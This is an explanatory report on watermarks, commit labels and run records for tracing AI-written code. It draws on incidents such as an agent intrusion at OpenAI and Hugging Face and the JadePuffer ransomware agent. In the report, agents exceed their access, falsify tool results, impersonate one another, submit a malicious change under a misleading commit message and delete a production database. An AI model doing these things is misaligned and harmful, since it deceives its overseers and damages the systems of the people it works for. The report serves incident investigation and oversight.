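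Those traces were not intended as marks. A watermark might have led Hugging Face to OpenAI sooner. One command is too short to test, but an investigator can pool thousands of them. If the log held 100,000 distinct tokens of the model's own writing, and the model had a real choice at only 2 percent of them, the expected z-score would be about 5 under the assumptions used earlier for the green-list test. That is high enough for a confident detection.

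The practical obstacles are larger than the statistical one. OpenAI would have had to watermark an internal research model that it never meant to release. Hugging Face would have needed a detector for each vendor, and unless it could run them itself, it would have had to send a log full of attack commands and credentials outside the company. Its own analysis kept that data on its systems, which it counted as an advantage. It also could have learned little from a negative result, because it thought the intruder might be using a freely downloadable model.

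Still, this is the strongest case for a vendor's mark among the three incidents. Identification on 16 July would have come four days earlier than it did, and OpenAI says agents were still gaining further access inside its systems on 19 July.

### Tying 70,000 messages to agent runs

Inside OpenAI, investigators already knew the vendor but needed to know which agent had done what. OpenAI invited three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, to study the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on a copy of the message board where about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts, each recording a single agent's run.

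Many messages contained a name that the agent had chosen for itself. The name was a clue to the right transcript but an unreliable one, because other agents could use the same name. To test how well messages could be matched to transcripts, the researchers drew 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search every transcript for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93. For six more it found the agent but not the action, mostly because the transcript had ended too early or a restart of the agent's environment had wiped that part. Given the sample size, the true share of messages traceable to an exact action could be anywhere from about 86 to 97 percent.

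The result depended heavily on which transcripts the researchers had. OpenAI first gave them about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That set contained only about 30 percent of the activity related to the attack. A simpler search, for the message board's name, brought the share of board activity covered to a little over 90 percent. If the harness had put a run identifier in every message, OpenAI could have listed the relevant runs on the first day.

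The researchers found other gaps too. The last column of the table suggests what could have filled each one.

| Missing evidence | Extent | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Time of each action | Transcripts gave only rough start and end times; most estimates were right to within a minute, the worst was nine hours out | A timestamp on every log entry |
| Lost activity | Slightly under 10 percent of what happened on the board | Copying each entry to another machine at once |
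| True tool results | Agents had falsified some results in at least 96 transcripts, apparently as small tests | A second log that agents can't reach |
| Proof that the board was intact | OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights | Regular copies, or hashes of them, kept elsewhere |
| Proof of who sent a message | Anyone could post under any name | A signing key for each agent, issued by the harness |

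A hash chain would not have exposed the falsified tool results, because they were already false when they were logged. Logins were also of limited use. OpenAI reports that until early July, many of its test workloads shared one credential for the server that later hosted the board, so the credential alone couldn't identify an agent.

Some agents tried to solve the naming problem themselves. On 13 July, one agent admitted on the board that it had posted under another's name by mistake. Agents then began to publish public keys and sign their messages, mainly when telling others to stop or go ahead. By the end of that day, 19 agents had signed 429 messages, well under 1 percent of the total. Wijk and colleagues point out that there was no independent check on who owned each key. A valid signature showed only that a message came from whoever had first published the key, so an investigator still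 had to find out which run that was. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

In another case, an agent opened a draft pull request containing a malicious change in a private Hugging Face repository, with the commit message "isolated diagnostics". A watermark would have confirmed that a model wrote the message, and a signature would have confirmed which agent submitted it, but only the code and the transcript showed that the message was false. Even then, the deception was easy to miss, since the AI agent that summarised the episode for the researchers did not make it clear.

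Simon Willison's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's remark that agents greatly increase the volume of evidence defenders have to interpret. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 worth of AI in six days and still had to rely on agents they considered unreliable for much of the analysis. Run identifiers would have made the search shorter and more certain, but someone would still have had to read the results.

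### JadePuffer's comments

Outside attackers have no reason to label their work, and they can choose a model without a watermark. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, nevertheless concluded that an AI agent had carried out an entire ransomware attack, which encrypted 1,342 configuration entries and deleted whole databases. His team at the security company Sysdig captured more than 600 separate pieces of code that the attacker sent.

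Clark's best-known evidence is that short, single-use commands had comments on why each step was worth taking and which database was the largest. People rarely write such comments in code they will use once, while language models do so by default. But scripts that a person requested from a chatbot and ran by hand would contain the same comments, so the comments alone show that a model wrote the code but not whether a person or the model was in charge.

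The timing is stronger evidence of an agent. Thirty-one seconds after one login failed, the attacker sent a 15-line correction that fixed the specific fault. A prepared script can react that fast, but only to faults its author expected, and Clark describes several different faults. The attacker also responded to text planted on the target in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text. This evidence came from timestamps and a record of actions, the same kinds of record that mattered in the other two incidents.

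Clark could not say who had instructed the agent or how. The payment address in the ransom note is a well-known example from Bitcoin's documentation, but it is also a working account. Without access to the agent's instructions, Clark could not tell whether the model had reproduced the address from its training data or the operator had supplied it. The comments were not reliable about facts either. According to one, the attacker had already copied the data to another server, but Clark found no evidence of that.

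A provider's watermark could have helped here. Comments are the best place in code for a watermark, and attackers don't always consider watermarks when choosing a model. Clark mentions that some run agents on stolen access to commercial models. If the watermark were detected, the provider would know to search its logs for the account. The account may belong to another victim, but the provider can at least shut it down.

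Investigators can lose that opportunity quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* reports that the attacker returned to the same server with a different kind of program, which Sysdig described on 20 July. Both that article and The Stack's *Agentic hacker using ransomware to destroy AI models* note that the program was compiled and packed. Compiling translates code into machine instructions and discards the comments, along with any watermark in their wording, even if the attacker isn't trying to hide anything.

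### The failed checkout, mark by mark

The online shop's engineer can end the outage without any mark, because Git shows that the connection limit fell from 200 to 20 and she can restore the old value. The marks matter the next morning, when she has to explain the change and find out whether the same mistake exists elsewhere.

The table shows what she could learn from each mark if the shop had used it. The attestation is the one from the earlier example, where the agent runs on the shop's own server.

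| Question | Watermark | Label | Attestation | Run record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was it a machine? | Probably, for the message; no answer for the number | Yes, for the commit as a whole | Yes, for the commit as a whole | Yes, for the edit itself |
| Which model? | The vendor at most | The model's name, if true | The model the server requested | The model the harness logged |
| Which agent run? | No answer | No answer, unless it links to the session | Only with a run identifier | Yes |
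| On whose authority? | No answer | No answer | Who approved the change | Who asked for it, and in what words |
| Has the text changed since? | No answer | No answer | Not since the commit | Whether the commit matches the agent's edit |

The watermark, the label and the attestation together would give her a model's name and a person to ask, J. Lind, but not the reason for the 20.

Now suppose the shop had kept the run record and put its identifier in the commit. She opens the record and finds the developer's request to make the connection settings consistent. A few steps later, the agent read the settings of a small internal reporting tool, which had a limit of 20. In its next action, it gave the checkout service the same limit. The commit contains the same edit, so nobody changed the number before it was committed.

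That answers all five questions and gives the likely cause, which is that the agent took "consistent" to mean "identical". The record shows that the agent read the reporting tool's settings just before making the choice, but it can't prove that they led to it. Even so, the engineer can now check the rest of the run for other services with a new limit of 20, and the developer can word the next request differently.

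### How much "AI or not" tells an investigator

Bits, the unit used earlier for a token's entropy, also offer a way to compare these answers. One bit cuts the number of equally likely possibilities in half. If a share p of all code comes from AI, then learning whether a given piece does is worth on average

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. With p = 0.9, a perfect mark would give an investigator there an average of 0.47 bits of information about whether AI or a person wrote a contribution. Most of that average comes from the rare cases where a person wrote it, which provide 3.3 bits each. The usual answer, that AI wrote it, provides only 0.15 bits. A detector that finds 80 percent of AI text and wrongly flags 1 percent of human text would lower the average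 to about 0.20 bits.

Identifying one run among 10,000 equally likely ones takes log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits of information, about 28 times what the perfect mark provides. The next table starts with 10,000 agent runs spread evenly over 30 days.

| What the investigator learns | Bits towards finding the run | Runs left |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent wrote it | 0 | 10,000 |
| Which of four equally common models | 2.0 | 2,500 |
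| The day of the run | 4.9 | 333 |
| The hour of the run | 9.5 | 14 |
| The run's identifier | 13.3 | 1 |

A reliable timestamp is therefore far more useful than the model's name. Every commit already has a timestamp, but its author can set it to any value. A four-digit hexadecimal identifier can distinguish 65,536 runs and fits easily in a commit trailer. Even half of its 16 bits is hard to fit in a hidden watermark, since SynMark's eight-bit message would be recovered without error less than half the time.

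Every message on the board in OpenAI's investigation came from an agent, so an "AI" mark would have given investigators no information. About 95 percent of the agents ran on the internal research model and 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol, so a mark naming the model would have provided only 0.29 bits of information on average. Identifying one agent among 1,200 equally likely candidates requires 10.2 bits.

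Bits measure how much a clue narrows the search, not how much the result matters. If a company forbids agents to change its payment code, learning that an agent did so may be enough to settle the inquiry.

### Text that has lost its records

A bare "AI" mark is more useful when an investigator can't get better evidence, such as when text has been copied out of its repository. Suppose somebody pastes an agent's explanation of the checkout settings into the shop's staff handbook. The handbook shows who pasted it, so a new employee may take it for a colleague's advice. If the label had been copied with the text, she would know to check the explanation before relying on it.

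The PocketOS incident provides a small real example. The summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, is labeled "AI generated". It mentions significant data loss, but The Verge reports that the data was eventually recovered. A reader whom the label prompted to look further could have learned of the recovery. Unlabeled text can be wrong too. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* says at one point that production code was deleted, when it was the production database.

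Marks can also help when logs are lost. When some of the transcripts from OpenAI's tests were incomplete, Wijk and colleagues could often still attribute a message to an agent because the agent had put its name in the text. Those names were unauthenticated, but they were better than nothing. If a developer has wiped his laptop, a label naming only the vendor could also help, because the investigator would know which company may still have a copy of the session.

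Outside contributions may be the most common case. A volunteer who maintains an open-source project can't demand the run record of a stranger's agent, which is on the stranger's computer if it exists. Agents are also rarer in open-source projects. Agents wrote 5.9 percent of commits in the repositories that Horikawa and colleagues studied, so a reliable "AI" mark on a commit there provides 4.1 bits of information, compared with 0.15 bits at Anthropic.

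Even so, a watermark might not have settled the dispute over the media player, in which a contributor said he had used AI only for autocompletion. The pull request added 8,770 lines, which was enough to test. But a watermarked model marks both short completions and an agent's commits, so a positive result would have been consistent with both his account and the maintainer's suspicion. It could have contradicted him only if he had denied using AI at all.

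## Do marks help people review and supervise agents' work?

A team can use marks before anything fails, most directly by sending labelled changes to stricter review. Labels also let researchers track how much code agents write and how often people have to fix it, and they might help keep generated code out of training data. There is little evidence so far that an AI label by itself helps reviewers find more defects.

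### A merge rule and the change it misses

A hosting service can check a pull request for labels before it allows a merge. A simple rule might be:

1. If an agent's account opened the pull request, or any commit in it has an AI trailer, require the full test suite and approval from a person who did not run the agent.
2. Otherwise, require the quick tests and one approval, which may come from the review agent.

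The rule runs before the merge, so squashing can't remove the labels first. But it applies less strict checks to an agent's change that has no label. In the failed checkout, the developer had switched off his co-author line, so the rule would have accepted the quick tests and the review agent's approval.

How many agent changes a rule catches also depends on which parts of the pull request it checks. A rule that checked only the account and description would have caught about 28 percent of the agent changes that Barrak and colleagues identified, since the rest came from silent agents. Checking every commit would catch more.

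Some teams try to detect missing labels from the wording of commit messages. Vaughan's *Agentic Very Much* gives a script that rejects a message containing "refactor", "implement", "add support for" or "fix issue" unless it also contains "Co-authored-by". A person who writes "Fix issue 212" for their own change has to skip the check with an option that agents can also use. An agent's unlabelled message also passes if it avoids those phrases, as "Make connection settings consistent" does. If every change made without AI had to carry a "no AI" label, the rule could instead send any change with neither label down the stricter route.

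### What an AI label does to a reviewer

The stricter route may also depend on how reviewers react to the label. Measuring that reaction requires an experiment that varies the label but keeps the code the same. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had Microsoft engineers each review four pieces of code, with commit messages randomly assigned to say that the author had or had not used AI. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked practitioners' eyes as they read human-written code, parts of which were labelled AI-generated in a comment.

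In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked participants to choose between two security patches, both written by language models. They then falsely told the participants that a person had written one patch and a language model the other, and let them choose again.

Butler and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises two more, one led by Singh and one by Tang.

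| Experiment | Participants | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Butler and colleagues | 447 engineers | No detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, or on the number of comments |
| Khojah and colleagues | 32 practitioners | Up to 60% more time looking at the code, but no finer reading |
| Iannone and colleagues | 79 students, 14 professionals | 17% dropped their patch when told a model wrote it, 6% when told a person did |
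| Gai and colleagues | Company engineers | Reviewers rated the author 9% less competent |
| Singh and colleagues | 385 developers | No clear effect on whether they accepted a revision |
| Tang and colleagues | 28 students | More checking and better repairs |

Familiarity with AI probably explains much of the disagreement about bias. At the Chinese company, reviewers who had adopted AI tools showed almost no penalty, and 98 percent of the Microsoft engineers used AI to write code. The professionals in the patch experiment switched equally often regardless of the stated source, but with only 28 choices in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Some Microsoft engineers may also have overlooked the label, since Butler and colleagues did not check whether they had noticed it. The engineers did respond to another label, rating identical code lower when its author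 had a junior title.

On a 25-line piece of code, the label added about 15 seconds of looking, but that does not necessarily mean a better review. The length of participants' eye jumps, which indicates how finely someone reads, stayed the same. Some participants went back and forth between the code and the prompt, which was included in the label, and this may account for part of the extra time. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the code but did not measure how many of them participants found.

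The experiment led by Tang found better work, but its participants were repairing code, which is a different task from deciding whether to accept someone else's code. In the experiment led by Singh, developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex, regardless of the label. A merge rule is therefore more likely to catch defects through the extra tests and the second reviewer than by making the first reviewer more careful.

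A label can even make reviewers less careful. One test manager in the eye-tracking study expected a language model to make fewer logical errors than a person, and said they paid little attention to labelled code unless they had time to spare.

### Separating the label from the code

In ordinary work, AI-labelled changes differ from human ones in their code as well as their label, so it is hard to tell which of the two reviewers are reacting to. *Plausible Is Not Enough* surveyed 239 practitioners, and 65 percent initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 44 percent would block an AI-written change, compared with 19 percent for a human one. These answers may reflect prejudice, but they may also reflect experience with AI-written changes that were larger or worse explained.

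Self-reports also describe what people believe they do, which may differ from what they actually do. Many participants in the eye-tracking study said they read labelled code more thoroughly, but the recordings showed only that they looked at it for longer.

Acceptance rates in real repositories have the same problem. If maintainers reject labelled pull requests more often than unlabelled ones, the code may be worse, the maintainers may dislike AI, or both may be true. To separate these explanations, a project would have to hide the label from a random half of its reviewers.

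### How often does agent code need fixing?

If agents' code needs more repairs than people's, reviewers have a reason to check it more strictly. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code in 182 open-source repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. They identified agents' commits by author name, email address and co-author line. They tracked each added line until a later commit changed or deleted it, and compared agents' lines with people's in the same repository.

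| Type of later change | Rate for agents' lines relative to people's | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Any change | 11% higher | 15% lower to 45% higher |
| Correction of any kind | 49% higher | 5% to 112% higher |
| Revert | 42% higher | 43% lower to 254% higher |

Only the difference in corrections is statistically significant. After 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0 percent of the lines agents wrote and 2.7 percent of those people wrote, which is a modest difference for any single change.

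This method counts unlabelled AI work as human. Suppose a fifth of the supposedly human lines came from agents and needed fixes as often as the labelled ones. The true human rate would then be about 2.4 percent, and agents' lines would need fixing 68 percent more often than people's instead of 48 percent. Xia and Miller accept that hidden AI use may make the two groups look more alike than they are. The method could also overstate the difference, for example if developers leave the label on code they haven't checked and remove it from code they have.

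Nobody knows how large the hidden share is. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, checked 200 of the pull requests that AIDev lists as human and found visible evidence of AI in 5.5 percent, close to Ghaleb's figure. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, looked for agents' configuration files in projects created after August 2025. Of the 7,680 projects that had or mentioned such files, more than a quarter had no commit the researchers could attribute to an agent.

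Counts also depend heavily on which label a researcher searches for. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found 28,154 Claude Code commits by searching for the agent's account, and 850,157 after adding signatures in commit messages. It found only 843 Codex commits, although AIDev lists more than 814,000 Codex pull requests. Khosravani and Mockus attribute this gap to squash merges that erase the agent's name.

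Revert rates differ by agent. Projects using Claude Code reverted 1.1 percent of its commits and 1.6 percent of people's. Projects using OpenHands, an open-source agent, reverted 1.4 percent of its commits and 1.0 percent of people's. Both results fall within the range for reverts in the table above, but a team can't rely on an average across all agents to judge whether its own agent's work will last.

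The same labels can produce different results depending on the analysis. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab analysed one set of merged code in 88 ways. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories showed that developers changed code by the agent Devin sooner than human code. Only 3 showed this after they accounted for how one commit often changes many lines in a repository at once. When they applied Xia and Miller's approach to their own data, the result for corrections depended on how they classified the purpose of each commit.

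A label can also distort that classification. In the team's earlier work, a loose search for the keyword "auth" matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits. This doubled the apparent difference between why agents' code was changed and why people's code was.

A company can avoid some of these problems by recording authorship as people work. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) describes tools that log whether AI or a person produced each changed byte. Such a log doesn't depend on anyone remembering to add a trailer, but it covers only the tools the company controls.

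### Keeping generated code out of training data

Companies train coding models partly on public repositories, which now contain output from many earlier models. Khosravani and Mockus warn of a feedback loop in which generated code degrades the data for future models. To avoid this, a company could use marks to exclude generated code from its training data.

A company that used labels to filter agents' work out of its training data would remove only part of it. A filter that recognised only Claude Code's account would miss about 97 percent of the Claude Code commits that Khosravani and Mockus found. Labels are also attached to commits, while a training set may consist of whole files. In that case, the company would have to trace each line back to its commit and decide what to do with files that are only partly labelled.

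A watermark stays with the text when someone copies it, and false alarms matter less when filtering data than in an audit. If a filter wrongly discards 1 percent of human files, the company loses a little data without accusing anyone. The harder problems are that code can carry only a weak watermark and that each provider can usually detect only its own watermarks.

The most reliable way to filter for human-written code is by date. Khojah and colleagues used code from before October 2021 to be sure that people had written it. Training a model only on code that old would leave out newer languages and libraries, so a company might use old code as the dependable core of its training data and add newer code, filtered as well as it can. It may also want to keep generated code that has passed good tests, in which case an AI label alone is a poor reason to discard code.

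### Does labelling encourage people to hide AI use?

Some people want labels so they can avoid AI-written code. PeskyPotato (2026), in *Thoughts on disclosing AI usage through commits*, asks developers to keep tagging their commits and uses the tags to avoid projects that rely heavily on AI. A project that labels its code honestly can therefore lose users and contributors. If a project bans AI-written code, a contributor who labels it honestly can have the pull request rejected.

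If maintainers use labels to decide which pull requests to skip, contributors have an incentive to leave the labels off. Suppose a maintainer receives 40 pull requests a week and has time to review 20. Agents wrote 20 of the 40, and 8 of the agent-written ones are labelled. If she closes those 8 unread, she still has 32 to choose from, including 12 from agents. The contributors who disclosed their use of agents have lost their chance of a review, and some of them will probably leave the label off next week.

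Her reason for wanting the labels is still good. Practitioners quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) say that agents produce code many times faster while the number of reviewers stays the same. Reviewers also have to work out what the code was meant to do, because there may be no author who can explain it. Without labels, a maintainer has to spread her attention evenly, guess from style which code an agent wrote, or favour people she already knows, which disadvantages newcomers who wrote every line themselves.

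The two positions conflict less if a label affects how a maintainer reviews a change, not whether she reviews it. She could ask for a test result and a short explanation in the contributor's own words, and promise to read any labelled pull request that has both. Contributors would then have less to lose by being honest. In the Microsoft experiment, where the label carried no detectable penalty, engineers rated their comfort with disclosing AI-written code at 6.2 out of 7. This shows that concealment isn't inevitable, though it doesn't prove that the lack of a penalty made them comfortable.

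### Should every change meet the same standard?

Many developers think a reviewer should judge the code and ignore its origin. In *AI attribution belongs in the docs, not the commit*, Cockayne (2026) compares a commit to a signature on a contract. He argues that whoever approves the change is fully responsible for it, so he tells his agents to leave their names out of commits. But he credits AI in documentation, and he labels automatic replies to the public because no person on his side has joined the conversation yet.

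He is right about the standard for acceptance. A wrong connection limit does the same damage whoever wrote it, and agents' higher average rate of corrections is weak evidence about any particular line. Strict rules based on risk, judged for example by which files a change touches, also work when the label is missing. The shop could have required a second person's approval for every change to its production configuration.

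But two changes that must meet the same standard can need different checks. A developer who writes a change by hand has normally thought about each line, while an agent's change may contain lines that nobody has thought about. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 29 percent of practitioners would pause the review of an AI-written pull request if its ownership were unclear, about twice the share who would do so for a human-written one. When a change is labeled, the reviewer knows to ask who has read and tested it, which she might not think to ask about a colleague's work.

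A label becomes a weaker prompt to reviewers as agents write more of the code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that reviewers may stop noticing a label that nearly every change carries, and recommends first deciding which review decision the label should influence. If agents write 90 percent of a company's changes, a rule for labelled changes applies to nearly all of them. Reviewers would learn more from a label that showed whether a person had read the change before submitting it.

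## What can a mark give away?

Anyone who can read a mark can use it, including competitors and attackers. Some marks reveal only that a certain provider's model was involved. At the other extreme, a run record may contain every password and customer name the agent came across.

### Watermarks and their detectors

A plain statistical watermark reveals the least. Someone with the key can learn that Claude probably wrote or processed a text, but not who asked for it. Anthropic says that neither the watermark nor its key contains anything about the user, their organisation or their chats.

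A provider could give each customer a different key, then identify the customer behind a text by trying every key on it. With a million keys, a threshold of about z = 5.6 would limit the chance of any false match to 1 percent. Under the earlier green-list assumptions, a single 60-line commit would rarely reach that threshold, but three together usually would. Anthropic's statement rules out this kind of identification for Claude. A provider that stores its customers' outputs may not need a watermark to identify a customer, since it can search the outputs for a matching passage.

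Checking text for a watermark can give away more than the watermark does. Anthropic offers detection through an API to approved organisations, which have to send Anthropic the text they want checked. An auditor who scanned 50,000 commits this way would hand over much of a private repository. Even from a few commits, Anthropic could guess which changes a company suspects, or that it has had an unannounced incident.

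Removing names and figures before sending the text would weaken the test, because each replaced token can distort five scores. Sending only the comments is a better compromise, since they hold most of the evidence. A detector on the auditor's own computer would keep the text private, but with today's schemes it would need the secret key, and anyone with the key can forge the mark.

### Twenty bits for a customer

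A multi-bit watermark could carry a customer number. Identifying one customer in a million would take 20 bits (log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9). If each customer had a thousand sessions, identifying one session among all of them would take 30 bits.

Only someone with both the key and the customer list could turn the number into a name. That would normally be the provider, or a court that orders the provider to help. But someone with only the key could still tell that two texts carry the same number. If a developer used one account for her job and for open-source work under a pseudonym, that could be enough to connect the pseudonymous work to her job.

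Errors in the message protect customers less when a key holder can combine several commits. At SynMark's best accuracy of 89 percent per bit, a key holder would read all 20 bits correctly from one commit only about 10 percent of the time. But a customer's number is the same in every commit, so the key holder can take the most common value of each bit. With five commits, this would recover the whole number about 80 percent of the time. The 89 percent figure is for 8-bit messages, so a 20-bit number would probably need more code to be read as accurately.

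Claude Code has carried a hidden mark containing user data, though in its prompts rather than the model's output. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) reports that a developer called Thereallo found it in version 2.1.196. The program altered the sentence that gave the model the date, based on the user's API address setting and whether the computer used one of two Chinese time zones. According to Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did*, it swapped the apostrophe in "Today's" for a similar-looking character and could change the date's hyphens to slashes. Together, these two changes can sort users into four groups.

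An Anthropic engineer said the company had launched the experiment in March to catch unauthorised resellers and protect its models from distillation, the training of another model on their outputs. Anthropic then removed it. Thereallo found this marker by inspecting the program and its raw text. Nobody can read a statistical watermark that way, so customers largely have to trust Anthropic's account of what the watermark contains.

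### What labels reveal to attackers and defenders

A label reveals the tool, and often the model, to everyone who can read the repository. Cursor's Agent Trace format can also record the tool's version and links to the session and the prompt. Its example includes an identifier for the developer's workspace. A competitor could use a public project's labels to estimate when a company adopted an agent, who made it and how much code it wrote.

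Labels can also show attackers where to look. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, found leaked secrets in 3.2 percent of public commits with Claude Code's co-author line and 1.5 percent of public commits overall, according to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets*. An attacker who searched only labelled commits would therefore expect to find leaks about twice as often. Part of the difference may be due to size, since the median Claude Code commit that Horikawa and colleagues measured was nearly three times as long as the median human one.

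Version numbers in provenance marks help both attackers and defenders. Microsoft (2026) describes a flaw that could expose secret keys when Claude Code ran automatically on GitHub and read text from an attacker. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.128. Publishing these numbers would have shown attackers which projects still used an older version. It would also have let defenders list every run that used an older version and replace the keys those runs could reach.

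Defenders probably gain more from a version label than attackers do. An attacker can try the trick without knowing the version, and the label stops being useful to him once the project updates. A defender may need the old version numbers months later. A company can keep them in its run records and publish only the fact that it used AI. But if an open-source project did this, outside users couldn't search for affected commits themselves.

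Anthropic has had its own reasons to leave labels out. On 31 March 2026 it accidentally published Claude Code's source and blamed human error in packaging a release, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that developers found code designed to remove Anthropic-specific names, even "Claude Code", from work in public repositories, which made it look as if a person had written all of it. Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

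The security company Trend Micro describes this "undercover mode" as a way to stop the AI from accidentally revealing internal information, such as model codenames, when Anthropic's staff contribute to public projects. The developer Alex Kim, who analysed the leaked code, thought it reasonable to hide codenames but objected to an AI that pretends to be human. The Linux kernel's "Assisted-by: LLM" tag would disclose that an AI was used without revealing its codename.

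### Objections to marks in private code

When Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, customers could not turn it off, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes. Developers quickly responded with removal tools. One gained thousands of GitHub stars in less than a day, according to InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation*. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the worry that a press release drafted by a person could get an AI mark even if Claude only tidied or translated it.

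Anthropic published answers to questions about the watermark on 14 August. The table relates them to a company's private code.

| Concern | Anthropic's answer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone could trace code to the customer | The mark contains no customer data | Outsiders can't inspect the mark |
| The mark could affect who owns the code | It changes neither ownership nor users' rights | An opponent could still cite it in a dispute |
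| Claude could mark a person's work | Light corrections may leave too little to detect; translations do carry the mark | Heavy editing looks the same as authorship |
| Customers can't exclude their code | Anthropic can't yet limit marking by region, and code holds little of the mark | Customers outside the EU get it too |

The dispute in the second row could be about copyright. Since US law recognises only people as authors, an opponent might use the watermark to argue that no person wrote part of the code. The watermark would be weak evidence, because Claude may only have edited what a person wrote.

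These answers don't help a company that wants to hide its use of Claude altogether. If it wants to do so because a client's contract forbids AI-written code, the client has a fair claim to know. A company that only wants to keep competitors from learning which supplier it uses has a better objection. Its risk is small while few people can use the detector, but Anthropic plans to widen access.

### Secrets in prompts and run records

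Secrets can enter a run record without anyone typing them into a prompt. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a debugging command that listed the programs running on a computer. One of the listed commands contained an API key, which works like a password for a service. The key entered the agent's transcript, which the harness sent to the model's provider, and remained in the transcript in later turns.

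Files that agents use can leak in the same way. When a developer tells Claude Code to "allow always" a command, the program saves the whole command, including any password, in a settings file. The security company Lakera checked about 46,500 packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript software. It found 428 of these settings files, and 33 contained credentials, including tokens for publishing to npm.

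*Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets, 2,117 of them valid, in public GitHub files that connect agents to their tools. Instructions for agents are harder to scan because a password may appear in an ordinary sentence. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) notes that existing scanners, built for passwords in source code, don't cover such cases.

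Session links can also give away private information. In July 2026, people found shared Claude conversations through Google, including programming chats and work notes. Fortune (2026) reports that some were said to contain cryptocurrency wallet keys, names and addresses. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) includes Anthropic's explanation that nobody can guess these links, but that search engines can find a conversation once someone posts its link in public. A commit message in an open-source project is public too, so a session link there should always require a login.

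Even private histories can leak if the service that stores them has a flaw. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* describes incidents at Lovable, an AI app-building service, that exposed source code, database credentials and users' AI chat histories.

### Remedies and their cost to an investigator

An investigator loses almost nothing if the agent never sees credentials. A separate program can hold the real key and add it to a request after the agent has written it, so the key never enters the transcript. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) lists such designs as an open research direction. It also warns that repository scans miss secrets in temporary output that nobody stores. But withholding credentials doesn't protect customer data or unreleased plans that the agent needs to read.

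**Hashes** hide long prompts well but short values poorly. If a log contains only the hash of a connection limit between 1 and 10,000, an attacker can hash all 10,000 numbers in under a second and see which one matches. A keyed hash, which mixes in a secret, prevents this. The drawback is that an investigator can check a surviving copy of the prompt against the hash but can't recover a lost one.

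**Redaction** leaves the rest of the record readable, but the software has to recognise each secret. Entire, a tool that stores agent transcripts in a project's Git repository, doesn't guarantee its redaction, which can miss short passwords and doesn't scan images. Xia and Park planted 852 credentials in artificial transcripts. Their own system, SlotGuard, leaked none of them, but simple placeholders leaked 23.5 percent because some secrets were split up or embedded in other text.

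Crude redaction also removes evidence. If PocketOS's log had shown every access token as "REDACTED", an investigator could not have told whether the token the agent found was the one it later used to delete the database. SlotGuard replaces each secret with a realistic substitute and uses the same substitute throughout the session, so an investigator could compare the two tokens without seeing their real values.

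This also matters when software redacts an agent's transcript while the agent is working. On 200 test tasks, four models succeeded 93.5 to 100 percent of the time with the original text, 89.5 to 100 percent with SlotGuard, and 2.5 percent with generic redaction. But SlotGuard changes its keys between sessions, so a hidden file path is harder to follow from one session to the next. Khan and K S relied on readable paths to link sessions.

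**Restricted access** keeps the record complete. The commit carries only an identifier, which authorised staff can use to open the record. Entire's trailer contains such an identifier, but by default Entire stores its transcripts in the same repository as the code, so anyone who can read the code can read them too. Storing them in a separate repository avoids that. One form of the identifier also reveals to the millisecond when Entire created the record. Restricted access can cause delays, since an engineer on call at night may have to wake someone with permission. An outside maintainer may never get access.

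**Limits on storage time** work only if the company controls every copy. GitGuardian notes that copies of a repository, cached pages and colleagues' computers can preserve a secret after someone removes it from the original. Lakera adds that published npm packages are permanent. Deleting a record also doesn't disable any password in it. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64 percent still worked. A company that finds a leaked password should therefore replace it before cleaning up the record.

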